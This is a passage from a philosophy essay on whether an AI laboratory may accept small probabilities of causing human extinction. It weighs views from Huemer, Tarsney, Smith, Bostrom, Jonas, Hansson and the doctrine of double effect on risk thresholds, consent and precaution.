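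This works only because the two shots endanger different people. Huemer notes that the problem returns when two acts endanger the same person, though he grants that such cases are rarer. Every case involving extinction is of this kind. Both of the laboratory's projects threaten everyone alive, so each person's risk of dying is 0.9 in a million from each project and about 1.8 in a million from both. The person-by-person limit therefore forbids carrying out both projects, as the collective limit did.

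The approach suits extinction well in one respect. If a project either kills everyone or kills nobody, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of extinction, *p*. Anyone can therefore object to the project on their own behalf, without appealing to the rights of humanity as a whole.

But the limit no longer gives survival any special priority. A project that was certain to kill 7,200 people, chosen at random from all eight billion, would also put each person at a 0.9-in-a-million risk of death. Under the person-by-person limit, this project is no different from one with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, although only the second could end humanity. Huemer gives a similar example, in which a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities,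 picked at random, each with a million innocent people. Each resident then faces a 10% risk, so a limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows the soldier to destroy a city.

It also leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Lee-Stronach observes that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's argument needs duties owed to particular people, since a duty to avoid harming whoever is affected would mean adding the skiers' risks together again. But nobody can identify the particular people who will never exist.

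In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach suggests a better way to decide how to count risks. If particular groups might bear an unfair share of a danger, such as children crossing roads at weekends, an official should look at each group's risk. If a danger falls evenly on everyone, as in a catastrophic nuclear disaster, the official may care only whether it happens at all, whatever the cause. Extinction fits the second description, so a limit on it should cover all the projects under consideration together. That removes the contradiction for projects planned at the same time, but a series of separate decisions is harder to handle.

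### Dominance and separate choices

Tarsney looks for a threshold that is not arbitrary. He uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but both have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the first could pay $2.

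In his main example, a man with tickets to a big game thinks he may have promised to help a friend paint her house that day. By the man's values, keeping a promise is the best possible outcome and breaking one is the worst. If he made no promise, going to the game is better than painting. When the probability that he promised is at least one half, painting dominates going to the game. At 49% it no longer does, because going to the game gives him a 51% chance of an outcome at least as good as seeing the game without breaking a promise, and painting gives him only a 49% chance.

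If the laboratory ranks causing extinction and avoiding it in the same way, refusing to build dominates building only when *p* is at least one half. When *p* is one in ten, dominance does not settle whether to build. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement and accepts that a judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He adds that the threshold can fall almost to zero when people are very uncertain about the value of their options for other reasons, as a laboratory surely is. But the threshold then also depends on how much the laboratory gives up by choosing the safe option, so a larger benefit would justify a larger risk, which a defender of lexical priority was trying to rule out.

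Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem by judging each choice separately, then judging a combination by the verdicts on the choices in it. The marksman may shoot both skiers because he may shoot each one. Even if a single bullet would hit both, Tarsney says the marksman is making two choices, provided he could have shot them separately. If he could only shoot both or neither, he is making one choice and must not shoot. Tarsney finds this extremely counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse.

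A fixed limit on risk seems a bad rule for extinction. Suppose the limit is one in a thousand and a laboratory plans a thousand projects, each with a one in ten thousand risk of causing extinction. Together they carry about a 9.5% chance of extinction. Approving them as one programme would break the limit, but the laboratory could comply by approving the same projects one at a time.

Tarsney also argues against absolutism, and people who rank survival above every other good can answer this argument more easily. Most people think someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, and it is hard to see why one person may not do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. Through such steps, Tarsney concludes that someone may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. The steps work because the people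 already saved stay saved when a later gamble goes wrong. Extinction would also destroy what the earlier gambles had gained, so a thousand risks of extinction may be unacceptable together even if each is acceptable alone, including to someone who weighs every risk against its benefits.

### Ignoring the smallest risks

The ranking would be easier to accept if people could ignore very small risks to survival. Philosophers call a probability *de minimis* if it is small enough that a decision-maker may treat it as zero. Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring a possibility when it is much less probable than the likeliest alternative. In one of his examples, a higher speed limit has a 0.1% chance of a very bad outcome, scored at −1,000, and the old limit has a 45% chance of a mild one, scored at −2. The expected harm to safety is 1 for the higher limit and 0.9 for the old one, so an official who puts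 safety first must keep the old limit. If the official ignores anything with odds longer than 99 to 1, the very bad outcome no longer counts and the higher limit becomes the better choice.

Extinction is also improbable, but it is far worse than the alternative, so ignoring it because it is improbable seems mistaken. With the same cut-off, the laboratory could disregard a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone. Lee-Stronach would answer that the cut-off is not fixed, and that the right one is whichever best serves the official's ranked values when followed as a rule, given the stakes, the evidence and the time available. A busy official does better by not studying every remote possibility, but a laboratory with everyone's survival at stake and years to decide has time to study them, so its cut-off would be very close to zero.

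Martin Smith develops this idea in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, where he also gives each outcome two scores, so that a death is (−1, 0) and a mild headache is (0, −1). On his reading, headaches do not count until people have taken appropriate precautions against death, but a death is not infinitely worse than a headache. Reducing the risk of death to a de minimis level is precaution enough, so a person may drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend despite the minute chance of a fatal accident.

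Smith then shows how ignoring small chances can go wrong. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned, the rest are painkillers, and any outcome with a chance below one in five million is ignored. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is over the limit. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so a person who lists the ten pills separately can ignore them all. Listing every pill separately is even worse, because every outcome is then below the limit and there is nothing left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach's odds prevent that last problem, but Smith proves that the verdict can still change with how finely someone divides the outcomes. A laboratory could exploit this by listing extinction through an engineered virus, war, agricultural failure and so on as separate outcomes, until each was unlikely enough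 to ignore.

Smith repairs this by defining de minimis risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. He calls this normic risk. A crash on a short drive with a sober driver and sound brakes would need explaining, but drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, however large the pile. Dividing a normal outcome more finely can't make all its parts abnormal, so listing the parts separately doesn't make the whole risk de minimis.

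For the laboratory, this makes the source of *p* more important than its size, which seems sensible. If extinction could occur only through a breakdown of well-tested physics, it would be an extraordinary event and the laboratory might ignore it. If nobody understands what the system will try to do, a lethal result would need no special explanation, and the laboratory would have to count even a one-in-a-billion chance.

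Normic risk also removes the agglomeration problem. Under Smith's rules, extinction caused by either of two projects is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two individual outcomes. If each project's risk is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the combined risk, even for a thousand such projects with a total extinction probability of 9.5%. Smith admits, however, that his model can classify a probable outcome as de minimis. He finds this troubling and leaves the problem open.

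### Bostrom's near-lexical rule

The best-known practical rule of this kind is Bostrom's maxipok. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he advised people who want to benefit humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule is lexical, since no other benefit could justify even a slightly lower chance of an OK outcome.

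Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He argued that the future at stake is so large that reducing the risk will usually do more good than anything else an altruist could attempt. The rule therefore depends on weighing survival against other goods, and it would no longer hold if the estimates changed enough. Someone who thought the future would be short or bleak would have much less reason to follow it.

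He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can remove every chance of extinction, the worst case is extinction whatever people do, and maximin would imply that they should enjoy themselves while they can. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it depends on probabilities.

Maxipok does not put survival first either, because existential catastrophes include lasting losses that people survive. Suppose the laboratory's system would raise the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand but lower the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by one in a thousand. Under maxipok, building it would be the better choice, but anyone who gives survival lexical priority would have to refuse to build it.

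### What a defender of survival can still say

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If certain extinction gives the laboratory a reason of finite weight *W* against building, then a probability *p* of extinction gives it a reason of weight *p* × *W*, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Defenders of lexical priority can consistently keep it if they rank options by humanity's total chance of survival and accept that schools and hospices will almost never affect the ranking.

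In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers a less demanding position, which limits how much lesser goods can be worth when they compete with a higher one. If the benefits of all possible projects together can never be worth more than a thousandth of the loss from extinction, the break-even probability, *B*/(*B* + *L*), can never exceed one in 1,001. No benefit could then justify certain extinction, or a one-in-ten chance of it, but a large benefit could justify a one-in-a-billion chance. The limit also weakens the agglomeration problem, because projects share the same limited stock of value. Once one project has gone ahead, a second is worth less, so whether the second is permissible depends on the first.

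This is a timid view in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because beyond some point no further benefit makes up for a tiny increase in risk. Its defenders have to explain why curing one person should matter less because the laboratory has already cured others, and why the cap is a thousandth rather than a tenth. If they can, they can claim that some risks of extinction are too high for any benefit to justify, but not that every risk above zero is.

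## Whether humanity's existence may be staked without everyone's consent

Even if other goods can outweigh survival, a laboratory may have no right to gamble with humanity's survival. A banker who bets a client's savings without asking wrongs the client, even if the odds are good and the bet pays off. Hans Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence would forbid the gamble even if everyone agreed to it, whereas other critics object only that nobody has asked the people in danger.

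### What a person may wager

Jonas made his case in a book of 1979, known in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* and in Spanish as *Principio de la responsabilidad*. He was worried mainly about damage to the environment and the redesign of human beings, but his argument covers any technology that might end humanity. Every action, he says, is partly a wager, because nobody controls all its effects. He then asks what a person may put up as the stake:

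1. Strictly speaking, people may stake only what belongs to them. But nobody could live by that rule, because human lives are so entangled that every act puts something of other people's at risk, and so does doing nothing. People have to accept some guilt for this, though they must still avoid recklessness, such as risking something important for a trivial aim.
2. Nobody may stake everything that other people have, above all their lives, for private gain or even to save their own life.
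3. A political leader may sometimes stake a nation's whole future for the nation's own sake, as in a decision to go to war. The purpose must be to escape a terrible future, never to win a splendid one, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.
4. The great ventures of technology aim to improve on what people already have, so the leader's excuse does not cover them.
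5. A leader who stakes a nation knows that humanity will still exist if the gamble fails. Nobody may use a means that could annihilate humanity, even to save a nation.

Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's conclusion from the English edition that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction. Jonas thought that the capacity to take responsibility was part of what made people human, and that technology might destroy it while leaving them alive and content. He would not have accepted that their contentment justified the loss.

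Jonas also considers consent. He argues that a leader who takes a nation to war can presume that its people agree, because the leader acts as their trustee. Nobody can ask future people whether they agree never to exist, and Jonas thinks it almost lunatic to presume that they would. Even if they did agree, he says, it would not count, because humanity has no right to suicide, though an individual may have one.

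The line between averting evils and making improvements is not firm enough to support the argument. Jonas allows that removing something intolerable is different from mere progress. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and researchers hoping to cure it could reasonably say they were removing an intolerable evil. The last step of his argument covers this case. A cure for cancer might excuse a great risk to some people, but not a risk to humanity, because humanity would survive without the cure.

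### Why the forecast of disaster should count for more

Nobody can reliably forecast the distant effects of a new technology, and Jonas saw that people would exploit this uncertainty by choosing the most favourable forecast, or by saying that too little is known to justify giving up a definite benefit. He proposes that when the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to a well-founded forecast of disaster than to an equally well-founded forecast of success. He gives three reasons.

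His first reason is that, as with hitting a target, there are many more ways to fail than to succeed. People can fail often in small matters, but even one failure is too many in matters that are irreversible and affect everyone. He says evolution works by small steps that never put the whole at risk, whereas modern technology takes a few very large ones. His second reason is that technology gathers momentum. People are free to take the first step but are then compelled to take the later ones, and the faster things move, the less time they have to correct mistakes. His third reason is that people who want to redesign humanity must trust the judgement that evolution gave them, so they cannot consistently treat the product of evolution as too poor to be worth keeping.

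The point about momentum seems the most useful for judging a laboratory. If investors, customers and rivals would make a system hard to withdraw, the time to refuse it is before anyone builds it. The comparison with evolution is weaker. Evolution may never have staked all life at once, but more than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, so it is a poor model for keeping one species alive. The target argument also assumes that not shooting is safe. If humanity already faces serious dangers, doing nothing is also a gamble, and Jonas conceded that inaction puts other people's interests at risk too.

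Jonas then proposes a stricter rule than giving priority to bad forecasts. Descartes proposed treating anything doubtful as false in order to find out what is certain. Jonas reverses this by saying that people should treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe as certain when deciding what to do, though they need not believe it will happen. On his view, a laboratory with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction should act as it would if extinction were sure to follow.

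This brings Jonas to the same verdict as Schell, and he too sometimes speaks of infinite loss, but the rule does not depend on multiplying by infinity. He calls it a version of Pascal's Wager without the self-interest, and he criticises Pascal for staking a life that people actually have on an eternity that may not exist. Because the rule sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, it also need not imply that a one-in-ten risk is no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk. It forbids taking either risk, but taking the larger one can still be a much graver wrong.

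For humanity, Jonas says, an inadequate palliative is better than a promising cure that might kill the patient. He allows that an individual patient may choose differently. That difference is important for the rest of his argument, because the patient who accepts a dangerous operation gives consent, and Jonas has already said that humanity cannot. (Bostrom uses the comparison with surgery to reach the opposite conclusion.)

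### The duty that there be people

Jonas holds that humanity may not take the gamble even on its own behalf, because people have an unconditional duty to keep humanity in existence. They owe this duty to no one in particular. It does not rest on a right of future people to be born, since he says that only what exists can make a claim, so nobody violates the rights of people who never come into being. The happiness of future people is a lesser concern. A person who cared only about happiness could decide, if the outlook were bleak enough, that there should be no more people, and Jonas wants to rule that out.

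Jonas admitted in an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), that he had trouble finding a basis for this duty. He observed that Kant's test for moral rules does not supply one. Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle without contradiction, and the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction.

By 1979 Jonas had an answer, which the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* sets out. He argues that every organism works to stay alive, so purpose is a real feature of nature rather than a human projection. For a being with purposes, existing is better than not existing, and he takes this to show that existence is good in itself. Only humans can both recognise that good and destroy it, so they have a duty to protect it. His model for this duty is the newborn child, whose helplessness is enough to oblige its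 parents to care for it.

A parent's duty to a newborn supports Jonas's argument less well than he needs. A newborn exists and will suffer if its parents neglect it, but people who never exist do not suffer. Jonas himself acknowledges that the duty to care for a child differs from a duty to have one. The fact that organisms strive to survive also does not show that anyone ought to help them, since bacteria also strive to survive and people accept killing them with antibiotics. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, concludes that the argument needs a rational metaphysics that Jonas never established.

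Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, also finds the proof untenable but tries to save the conclusion. Many theories of justice specify what people owe to future generations but not whether there must be any. On such a theory, people do wrong if they leave their descendants a ruined world, but they can avoid that wrong by ruining it so thoroughly that they have no descendants. Tiarsmith argues that anyone who thinks a moral principle binding must also want to preserve the conditions for applying it, which include the existence of people. This inference is too quick, since a doctor has a binding duty to treat patients but no duty to make sure that there will always be patients.

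Even if such a duty exists, it would not establish the rule against staking humanity's existence. A duty to keep humanity going sets a goal, so, like the rule of putting survival first, it would require the laboratory to build any system that lowered the total chance of extinction. The rule against staking humanity's existence restricts what a person may do, and it would hold even when breaking it made survival more likely, much as many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person to prevent two other murders. Jonas argues for the goal but asserts the restriction without argument. This seems to me the largest gap in his case, and critics of his metaphysics tend to overlook it.

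### Whether the rule covers every risk

Young, in *Hans Jonas*, states the first principle of this ethics as a rule that human life must never be at stake, however small the probability of losing it. Jonas supports that reading in parts of the original text, where he says that even mere possibilities of this kind are unacceptable risks, and that no opposing possibility makes them more acceptable. But a few pages earlier, he gives priority only to serious possibilities of catastrophe that have enough evidence behind them, which he distinguishes from pessimistic fantasies.

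The two passages are consistent if evidence determines which possibilities count and their probability is then ignored. Crossing a street would be permissible because nobody has a serious account of how it might end humanity. A laboratory with a one-in-a-billion risk would have to stop if it could describe a credible way for its system to kill everyone. This test resembles Smith's proposal to ask how much explanation a disaster would need, and it means Jonas need not forbid everything.

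Jonas's rule also requires someone to make the difficult judgement of whether a possibility is serious. Before the Trinity test, as Häggström recounts, three physicists examined whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They found it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work highly desirable. The danger could have been a serious possibility or a fantasy that they had nearly finished refuting. If it was serious, Jonas's rule forbade the test, however small the physicists thought the chance. Jonas gives no way to tell how much analysis is enough to dismiss a possibility. Any answer would work much like a limit on *p*, since a possibility with almost no evidence behind it has a very low evidential probability.

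A laboratory might also appeal to the leader's excuse. According to Häggström, Aaronson defended accepting a 2% risk partly by arguing that much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. The laboratory would then be trying to avert the worst evil, the only purpose for which Jonas allows staking everything. Jonas denies the excuse when humanity itself is at stake, because humanity would survive a nation's failed gamble and so has more to lose from a larger one. That reason fails if humanity is in danger either way, and a rule against staking humanity's existence is no help in choosing between options that all stake it.

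The exception could therefore permit building a dangerous AI system, but only under narrow conditions. The system would have to avert a threat to humanity as a whole, so most of what laboratories promise, including wealth, scientific discovery and cures for disease, would not qualify. It would also have to be necessary, because Jonas says that only necessity can excuse such a gamble. If better vaccines and monitoring could control an engineered plague almost as well, a laboratory could not cite the plague as its reason for building something that might kill everyone.

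### Rules that forbid every option

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in environmental law and ethics under which people should act against a serious threat before science has fully established it. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined an extreme version, the "Catastrophe Principle". According to a student essay, *Final paper for PHIL321*, this principle requires an unconditional ban on any activity that has even a possibility of being catastrophic.

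Manson argued that this principle defeats itself, in the same way as Pascal's Wager. Pascal considered one God who rewards belief, but another possible god might punish it. The laboratory's system might kill everyone, but a ban might also push the work into a secret military programme that kills everyone, or leave humanity without the one tool that could have stopped a plague. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to rule out an action, the principle both requires a ban and forbids one.

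In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar objection without relying on far-fetched possibilities. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a dangerous drug may also delay one that saves lives. Every option carries real risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and ignore the rest.

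Jonas can dismiss Manson's inventions as fantasies, but Sunstein's objection is harder to dismiss, because there may be good evidence that both the risky action and the precaution against it are dangerous. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller instead defends precaution on grounds of self-interest, using reasoning parallel to Pascal's to persuade people who are unmoved by ethical arguments and doubt the models that predict catastrophe. Sunstein's objection applies to this argument too, since a prudent person must also consider what the precaution might cause.

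Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) proposes conditions for when precaution makes sense. Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, and borrows three conditions from Rawls for when following it is reasonable. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which rules out Manson's punishing god.

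The first condition holds for a real laboratory, because nobody knows how to calculate *p*. Many people would dispute the second. Someone in good health may care little about what the system offers, but someone with a fatal illness has a great deal to gain. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and refusing to build cannot do that if there is a realistic background risk of extinction. Gardiner's principle therefore makes a good case against building if the world is fairly safe and comfortable, but Bostrom's objection to maximin applies if it is dangerous.

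In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues instead limited the principle to "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for a car crash or a factory fire, because the harm is local. People cannot recover from ruin and try again, so even small risks of it build up, as in Häggström's series of releases. Like Jonas, they trusted nature's small, local experiments more than large human ones.

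The argument from repetition is much stronger when *p* is large. If a laboratory ran a one-in-ten risk every year, extinction would be more likely than not within seven years. At one in ten thousand, reaching that point would take about 6,900 years, and at one in a billion about 690 million, which is most of the time Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable. The argument is therefore a powerful reason not to run large risks repeatedly, but it gives little reason to reject a single one-in-a-billion risk, unless the laboratory's confidence in that figure is misplaced or many others are taking similar risks.

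People can also agree that the precautionary principle forbids risking ruin and still disagree completely about whether a particular plant or AI system risks it. Read and Burnham's *Risky Business* describes a Philippine Supreme Court decision to act against genetically modified crops on precautionary grounds. Some scientists attacked the decision as hostile to science, while its defenders cited recent work on the principle.

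### A right against risk

Another argument against the laboratory is that each person has a right not to be killed, and the laboratory is endangering eight billion people who never agreed to the risk. This argument does not depend on a duty to keep humanity going. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's right is itself a violation. If every chance counts, nobody may even drive a car, and the right leads to the same paralysis as Huemer's zero tolerance. If only chances above some limit count, a defender of rights has to explain the limit. People who believe in rights usually say that stealing a penny is still theft, and Nozick saw no principled way for them to excuse small probabilities when they do not excuse small thefts.

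He therefore considered letting people impose some risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. A mining company can pay for a house that its blasting destroys, but if a laboratory caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

Whoever imposes the risk could pay people in advance for bearing it. US regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million for each death they expect to prevent. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent to each person, or $80 million for everyone alive. A one-in-ten-thousand risk comes to $1,000 each and $8 trillion in total. A one-in-ten risk comes to $1 million each, which adds up to dozens of times what the world produces in a year, and many people would refuse to sell at that price anyway. Respecting a right against risk by compensating everyone can therefore cost very little when the risk is tiny,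 but it becomes impossible when the risk is large. These figures leave out future people.

Payment is still not consent, because a person who sends the cent back bears the same risk as everyone else. Doctors get consent by letting each patient refuse. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, asks whether this can work for projects that affect everybody. If every person has a veto, one refusal among eight billion stops the project, and almost no large undertaking could ever have gone ahead. But Hansson thinks it wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if individuals have no right to opt out.

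A universal veto would also protect people unevenly. Anyone could stop a project that endangered them, but a dying patient could not stop others from blocking a cure. A single objector could stop a vaccine or an asteroid defence as easily as a dangerous AI system, since each carries some risk to somebody.

Hansson suggested a more workable right in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from roads. A laboratory's project would meet it only if the people it endangers also share in its benefits. This would be hard for a private company, whose owners may collect most of the profit while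 a farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of death. But a project could meet the condition, so it does not rule out every *p* above zero.

### Asking the public instead

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for engineering projects on this scale, but that the AI companies still need democratic consent from the population at large. Even without a catastrophe, he says, their plans would upset every part of the labour market and transform society. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is central to the campaigns and voters understand it well, and in 2025 he saw no such elections.

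Approval through a political process is more practical than asking everyone, and it is how people settle other public risks. A city can build an airport without the agreement of every resident under the flight path. But those residents belong to the city that decides, whereas a national electorate is a small part of the population that AI could kill. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people. A vote there could give a laboratory authority over Americans, but it is hard to see how it could give authority over anyone else. Approval would have to come from something like an agreement among most of the world's governments, not all of which answer to their own people.

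Majority rule also has limits. A vote does not normally entitle 51% of people to take the lives of the other 49%, and constitutions exist partly to prevent this. Extinction is somewhat different because the majority risks its own lives too, so it has no reason to shift the danger onto others. That shared exposure seems a reasonable safeguard when the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but if it were one in ten, the people who lost the vote could fairly object that their neighbours' willingness to gamble does not justify forcing them to do the same.

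Voters also need to know what they are accepting. Someone who agrees to a one-in-ten-thousand risk has not agreed to a one-in-ten risk, and experts disagree about which of these risks the laboratory's project would impose. A vote held while *p* is unknown could not count as informed approval of the danger, but it could, for example, authorise an independent body to estimate the danger and stop the project if it is too high.

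### Whether extinction is different

Other projects also impose fatal risks without everyone's agreement, so a special prohibition on risking extinction needs some feature that they lack. The impossibility of compensating the dead is not enough, because driving is permissible even though it kills people who cannot be compensated. Extinction also removes the substitutes for compensation, since it leaves no relatives to support, no court to hear the case and nobody to learn from the mistake. Liability therefore cannot restrain the laboratory, which is a strong reason to require permission beforehand rather than punishment afterwards. This does not show that nobody could ever grant that permission.

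Climate change also imposes a risk that nobody can opt out of, whereas someone who dislikes nuclear power can move away from a reactor. Likewise, if the laboratory's system really would cure a fatal disease, patients who would gladly accept a one-in-a-billion risk cannot opt out of other people's decision to forgo the system. The distinction between imposing a danger and withholding a benefit may still put the burden on the laboratory, but it is less clear that this distinction makes even the smallest risk impermissible.

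The gamble is distinctive mainly because it affects future people. They cannot vote, and as Jonas remarked, what does not exist has no lobby. But they do not consent to anything else we do either, including bringing them into existence. If the gamble fails, they will never exist and so will have no wishes to override. If it succeeds, they will probably be glad of the benefits. Missing consent therefore cannot by itself explain what is wrong with preventing their lives. A critic must appeal either to the value those lives would have had, which then has to be weighed against the gamble's benefits, or to a duty to ensure that humanity continues, which Jonas failed to prove.

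Children give people who care about consent a stronger argument than future generations do, because children already exist. About a quarter of the people now alive are under fifteen. Suppose every adult voted to accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction in return for a cure for ageing. Parents may agree to dangerous treatment for a child, but only for the child's own good, and a healthy ten-year-old can wait decades for that cure. The vote would therefore expose two billion children to a risk that is plainly bad for most of them. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the same children would probably gain from the bargain, and their guardians could accept it for them in good conscience. Jonas would forbid the bargain at either level of risk if he thought the danger was real.

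## Whether it matters that extinction is foreseen but not intended

The people running the laboratory may object that they don't want anyone to die. They want to cure diseases, and extinction would defeat that aim. Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm that someone foresees as a side effect can be permissible even though it would be wrong to intend the same harm. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that people may kill an attacker if they aim to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

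The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a city to kill civilians and frighten the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Many people think only the first pilot acts wrongly. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) uses such a pair to illustrate the doctrine.

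### Four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good, or at least neutral, in itself;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

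Training and running a computer system is not wrong in itself, so the laboratory seems to meet the first condition of the doctrine of double effect. Jonas would instead describe the act as staking humanity's existence, and would call that wrong whatever the outcome. The doctrine can't settle which description to use, because it presupposes a list of acts that are wrong in themselves. Anyone who wants to put the laboratory's gamble on that list has to argue for it separately.

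A common test of whether someone intends a harm is whether their plan would have failed without it. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a discussion of criminal law, describes a terrorist who plants a bomb to damage property and realises that it may well kill someone. She may be as sure of causing death as a murderer is, but she does not intend it, because her plan would not have failed if nobody had died. By this test, the laboratory does not intend extinction, whether *p* is one in a billion or one in ten.

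The deaths are also not a means to anything. The cures would come from the system working, and they would help no one if everyone died. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a broader test, which also counts against harming people by deliberately involving them in a plan that depends on their involvement, even if the harm itself serves no purpose. A laboratory that tested its system in isolation would still pass. But a laboratory that released a system it did not understand, to learn from what went wrong among the public, would be using people in Quinn's sense and would need a stronger justification.

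The remaining condition is a proportionate reason. Relieving the pain of kidney stones, for example, does not justify a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor does not intend the death. According to Peter Cataldo, Catholic moralists have considered how bad the harm is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. For the laboratory, the certainty of the harm is *p*. Michael Walzer adds that people must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if doing so brings some loss or risk to themselves. A laboratory that could halve *p* by waiting a year, but refused because it would lose customers, would fail that requirement however good its cures were.

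The doctrine of double effect can lift an absolute ban on risking extinction, but it doesn't determine which risks are acceptable. Someone who accepts it still has to compare the danger with the benefit. A one-in-a-billion risk may well be proportionate to curing most diseases, and a one-in-ten risk probably is not, but the doctrine provides no way to locate the limit between them.

The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez denied that proportion was a matter of weighing, because he thought such goods and evils had no common scale. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982), he treats it as fairness instead. On this view, leaders must not inflict harm on enemy civilians, intended or not, that they would object to if the enemy inflicted it on their own people. The laboratory's directors could ask whether they would accept the same *p* from a rival in another country, in return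 for the same benefits. Directors who think a one-in-ten risk outrageous when somebody else runs it would fail this test if they ran that risk themselves. But directors who like to gamble would pass at almost any *p*, so someone still has to judge the size of the risk.

### Why absolutists reach for the doctrine

If causing a death were always wrong, nobody could permissibly fight off a murderer or attempt a dangerous operation. Absolutists can allow both by forbidding only intentional killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Catholic moralists may have brought such different cases under one principle because they needed to allow them while keeping an absolute ban on intentional killing.

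Forbidding only intended extinction also seems to make zero tolerance for risk defensible. Huemer notes that zero tolerance might become plausible if many acts had no chance of being the kind of act that absolutists forbid. Häggström's pedestrian cannot rule out causing a catastrophe but can apparently be sure of not intending one, so an absolute ban on intending extinction would not forbid what the pedestrian does.

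A ban on intending extinction would also permit the laboratory's work, even if that work had a one in ten chance of causing extinction. But people who say that no chance of extinction is acceptable usually have in mind developers who mean well and know the danger. An absolutist who relies on double effect can no longer object to the risk these developers take, because they don't intend extinction.

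Smith and Jackson doubt that the doctrine clears even the pedestrian of wrongdoing, since people cannot be certain of their own intentions. Huemer explains that this objection requires only some chance that unconscious intentions exist and some chance that one of them is murderous. He suggests that absolutists could respond by forbidding only conscious intentions. This response works better for a pedestrian than for a company, where thousands of people contribute to one system for their own reasons and nobody can check all of those reasons.

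Huemer's more serious objection concerns victims who may not be innocent, like the skiers on the mountain. The marksman certainly intends to shoot but cannot tell whether the target is innocent, so the absolutist faces Huemer's three options again.

An absolutist might reply that an act is wrong only if the person doing it is trying to harm someone innocent. Huemer imagines a terror bomber defending himself on these grounds, saying that he did not care whether the people in the city were innocent, and that the enemy would have been just as frightened if they had all turned out to be soldiers. Nobody should accept this excuse. Having good reason to think his victims innocent must be enough to make the bombing wrong, and the absolutist then has to say how good that reason must be.

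Uncertainty about whether the victims are innocent is a real difficulty for absolutism in general, but a smaller one for a ban on intending extinction. Anyone who intended to kill all of humanity would intend to kill two billion children, and could hardly doubt that the children were innocent.

### Threatening mass death in order to prevent it

Nuclear deterrence is harder to classify, because governments deliberately create a risk of mass death and need their enemies to believe in it. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny asks whether any use of nuclear weapons could be both morally justified and terrible enough to deter.

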